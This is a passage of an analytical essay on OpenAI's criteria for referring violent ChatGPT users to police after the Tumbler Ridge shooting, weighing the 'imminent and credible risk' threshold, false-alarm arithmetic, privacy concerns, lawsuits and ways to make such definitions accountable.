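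The decision had divided OpenAI's staff. Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user* summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation that relied on unnamed sources. According to this account, the user had described gun violence over several days. Some employees thought this might signal real violence and wanted to call the police, but OpenAI's leaders decided against it. At a meeting that summer, staff discussed about ten cases to work out criteria. Investigators wanted to report many more users than OpenAI's usual 15 to 30 a year, while the legal team argued for more privacy.

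O'Leary wrote in her letter that OpenAI had made its criteria "more flexible", so that a user might qualify for referral to the police without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. The standard was still an imminent and credible risk, but she wrote that OpenAI would now refer the account, which it had previously decided not to do.

### What the wording settled

The definition did rule out some cases. CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026) gives the 2025 threshold as "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". Breaking OpenAI's rules on violent content was therefore enough for a ban but not for a referral. A threat to damage property or a risk of suicide would not meet the threshold either.

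It gives no probability at which a risk becomes credible and no number of days within which harm is imminent. It also doesn't specify what evidence can stand in for a stated plan, or who decides when reviewers and managers disagree. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyber capabilities similarly refers to "many" systems without giving a minimum. The working criteria have to fill these gaps, but neither O'Leary's letter nor the April post gives those criteria in full.

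The word "imminent" is especially problematic because the shooting happened about eight months after the ban. If the user had no immediate plan in June 2025, OpenAI may have applied its definition correctly and still missed someone who went on to kill. That would be a failure of construct validity rather than carelessness. The company presumably wanted to prevent serious violence, and requiring imminence excludes violence that is months away. The requirement may be sensible if police can do little about a distant risk, but that would need a separate argument.

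O'Leary's assurance about the revised criteria is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because OpenAI already knew what the user had done when it reapplied them. A fairer test would mix the June 2025 conversations with a hundred others, hide the outcomes and ask reviewers who had never heard of the case to apply the new criteria. If the reviewers flagged this account but also 60 of the others, the criteria would have caught it only because they flag most cases.

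### Privacy and false alarms

According to CityNews, OpenAI justified a high threshold by saying that excessive enforcement can cause distress, for example when police arrive at someone's home unannounced, and that it raises privacy concerns. In CityNews' *Expert warns of incorrect flagging amid OpenAI standard review* (2026), the computer scientist Kevin Leyton-Brown predicts that a stricter system would produce more wrongful flags. He mentions automatic reporting of child abuse images, which has caught parents who photographed their own child in the bath.

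Would-be attackers are rare, which makes the problem worse. Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users, of whom 50 are planning an attack. Its software flags 45 of them, along with one in 10,000 of the harmless users, or about 50,000 people. Only about one in 1,100 flagged users is therefore planning an attack. If human reviewers then dismiss 99% of the flagged harmless users and none of the would-be attackers, 545 people remain, of whom 500 are harmless.

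OpenAI could still be right to report. By the cost formula, reporting all 545 is worthwhile if missing a planned attack is more than about 11 times as bad as making an unnecessary report. If the police could stop only one attack in ten, missing one they could have stopped would have to be more than about 111 times as bad. Many people would accept even that ratio. If "credible" meant "more likely than not", OpenAI would be treating an unnecessary report as at least as bad as a missed attack, which is hard to defend.

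The calculation leaves out harm to people nobody reports. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice* describes experts' concern that some users may stop discussing their mental health if they think the police might read what they write. It also quotes Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor, who warns that monitoring tools may flag minority groups more often. Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher, doubts that current technology can reliably tell a crime novelist from a criminal and thinks a credible threat shows up only in behaviour across several sessions.

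*More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026) argues against making companies lower their thresholds for reporting users to the police, since nearly everything people write passes through some technology company. Geist would judge OpenAI by whether it followed a sound process rather than by what happened later. But he thinks companies should have to disclose their standards and publish yearly counts of referrals. This seems reasonable, although nobody can judge the process without seeing the standard that staff applied.

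The Texas case in Mint's account shows why one terrible outcome isn't enough to evaluate the rule. A teenager there reportedly role-played shooting up his school and uploaded a map of it and a picture of himself with a gun. OpenAI didn't report him either, and employees knew of no violence by him since. This suggests that alarming conversations sometimes lead to nothing, though it doesn't make the decision right. A company that learns only from tragedies will leave such cases out when it evaluates its rule.

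### The lawsuits and the 200 referrals

British Columbia sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a federal court in San Francisco on 21 September 2026. Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge* reports that the province accuses them of negligence, aiding and abetting a mass shooting and supplying a defective product, and claims that one call to the police could have prevented the deaths. Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* adds that, according to the complaint, reviewers found a credible risk and recommended a referral, but leaders declined because the case didn't meet a "higher threshold".

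These are allegations. If the allegation about the reviewers is true, the staff may have agreed that the risk was credible but disagreed about whether it was imminent, or about who had the final say. Altman has apologised for not alerting the police. MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026) reports that OpenAI argued in a motion that other lawsuits over the shooting belong in Canada, where much of the evidence about its causes is. A lawyer's commentary, *British Columbia is suing OpenAI*, notes that no Canadian court has decided whether a technology company has a duty to warn in such circumstances.

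Outsiders can't check the central judgement because they can't read the conversations. Weichel's *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (2026) reports that British Columbia's attorney general said OpenAI had refused to share them with the government, although the company gave them to the federal police after the shooting. The province's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce information about its policies and its applications' interactions with the shooter. CityNews' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that the company has asked a court to review the order.

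On 30 October, OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, according to a French translation of its post in *OpenAI annonce des restrictions plus strictes sur les informations liées aux armes*. At that rate, it would make at least 800 a year, roughly 27 to 53 times the earlier figure of 15 to 30. The comparison is rough because the earlier figure comes from unnamed sources and the number of users may have changed. Still, such a large increase under the same headline standard suggests that the working criteria, more than the standard itself, determine which cases are referred.

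A higher number of referrals doesn't mean the referrals are better. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) points out that OpenAI gave no breakdown by outcome or place. The referrals could include many people who were about to commit violence or almost none.

### When a definition really constrains

A definition limits judgement only if somebody can tell when its owner departs from it. First, the owner has to set the definition before seeing the cases it will decide, or they could choose an answer and then write a definition to fit. OpenAI appears to have had its phrase about imminent and credible risk when it reviewed the account in June 2025. But if the report of that summer's meeting is accurate, staff were still using live cases to decide what the phrase required, so OpenAI seems to have set the wording in advance but not the criteria for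 applying it.

The owner should also publish its reasons, because people can't challenge a cut-off if they don't know what it is supposed to balance. OpenAI has named privacy and the distress of unnecessary police visits on one side and threats to life on the other, but it hasn't explained how much weight each gets or why the harm must be imminent. Its April post doesn't mention Tumbler Ridge, as Harrison Dupré complained in *OpenAI Just Published an Absolutely Bizarre Blog Post*, so readers couldn't learn from it which mistake the flexible criteria were meant to prevent. Publishing every detail would help dangerous users avoid detection, but OpenAI could explain how it weighs these harms without listing the phrases its software looks for.

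Changes need a dated record with the old and new wording. British police chiefs raised and then lowered their face-matching cut-off long before the public knew of either change, so outsiders could not object in the meantime. O'Leary's letter describes how OpenAI changed its criteria, but it doesn't give the old text or the date. The date matters because OpenAI had begun working with outside experts on the criteria several months before the letter. If the new version was in force before the shooting, applying it to accounts that OpenAI had already banned might have led to a referral in time. Any loosening of the criteria should therefore prompt a review of recent cases that fell just short. Canada's AI minister asked OpenAI to review earlier cases only after the deaths.

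Exceptions also have to be counted, in both directions. For OpenAI, these are cases in which leaders refuse a referral that reviewers recommended, or order one that reviewers opposed. If leaders overruled reviewers in two cases out of 200, the written criteria would largely determine referrals, but if they did so in 80, the real rule would be the leaders' own judgement. It would also help to have two trained reviewers assess the same flagged accounts separately. If they disagree about 30 of 100, the criteria leave a great deal to the individual reviewer's judgement.

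OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* already lists 28 emergency government requests for user data and 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child exploitation in the first half of 2026. OpenAI's first Community Safety Report, due in early 2027, will cover the second half of 2026, and the company has promised to include relevant data. The total number of referrals would be much more informative alongside the number of cases reviewers escalated and the number leaders declined.

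Finally, the owner has to compare the results with the target, in this case serious violence. Police could tell OpenAI whether each referral led to no action, a welfare visit or evidence of a planned attack. The company's post links to two news stories in which referrals helped, but a few selected successes can't show how many other referrals were false alarms. After the shooter's name became public, OpenAI searched for it and found a second account that its system for catching banned users had missed. To find misses, it could run the same search after every serious attack and report how many attackers had an account that its staff had seen and decided not to refer.
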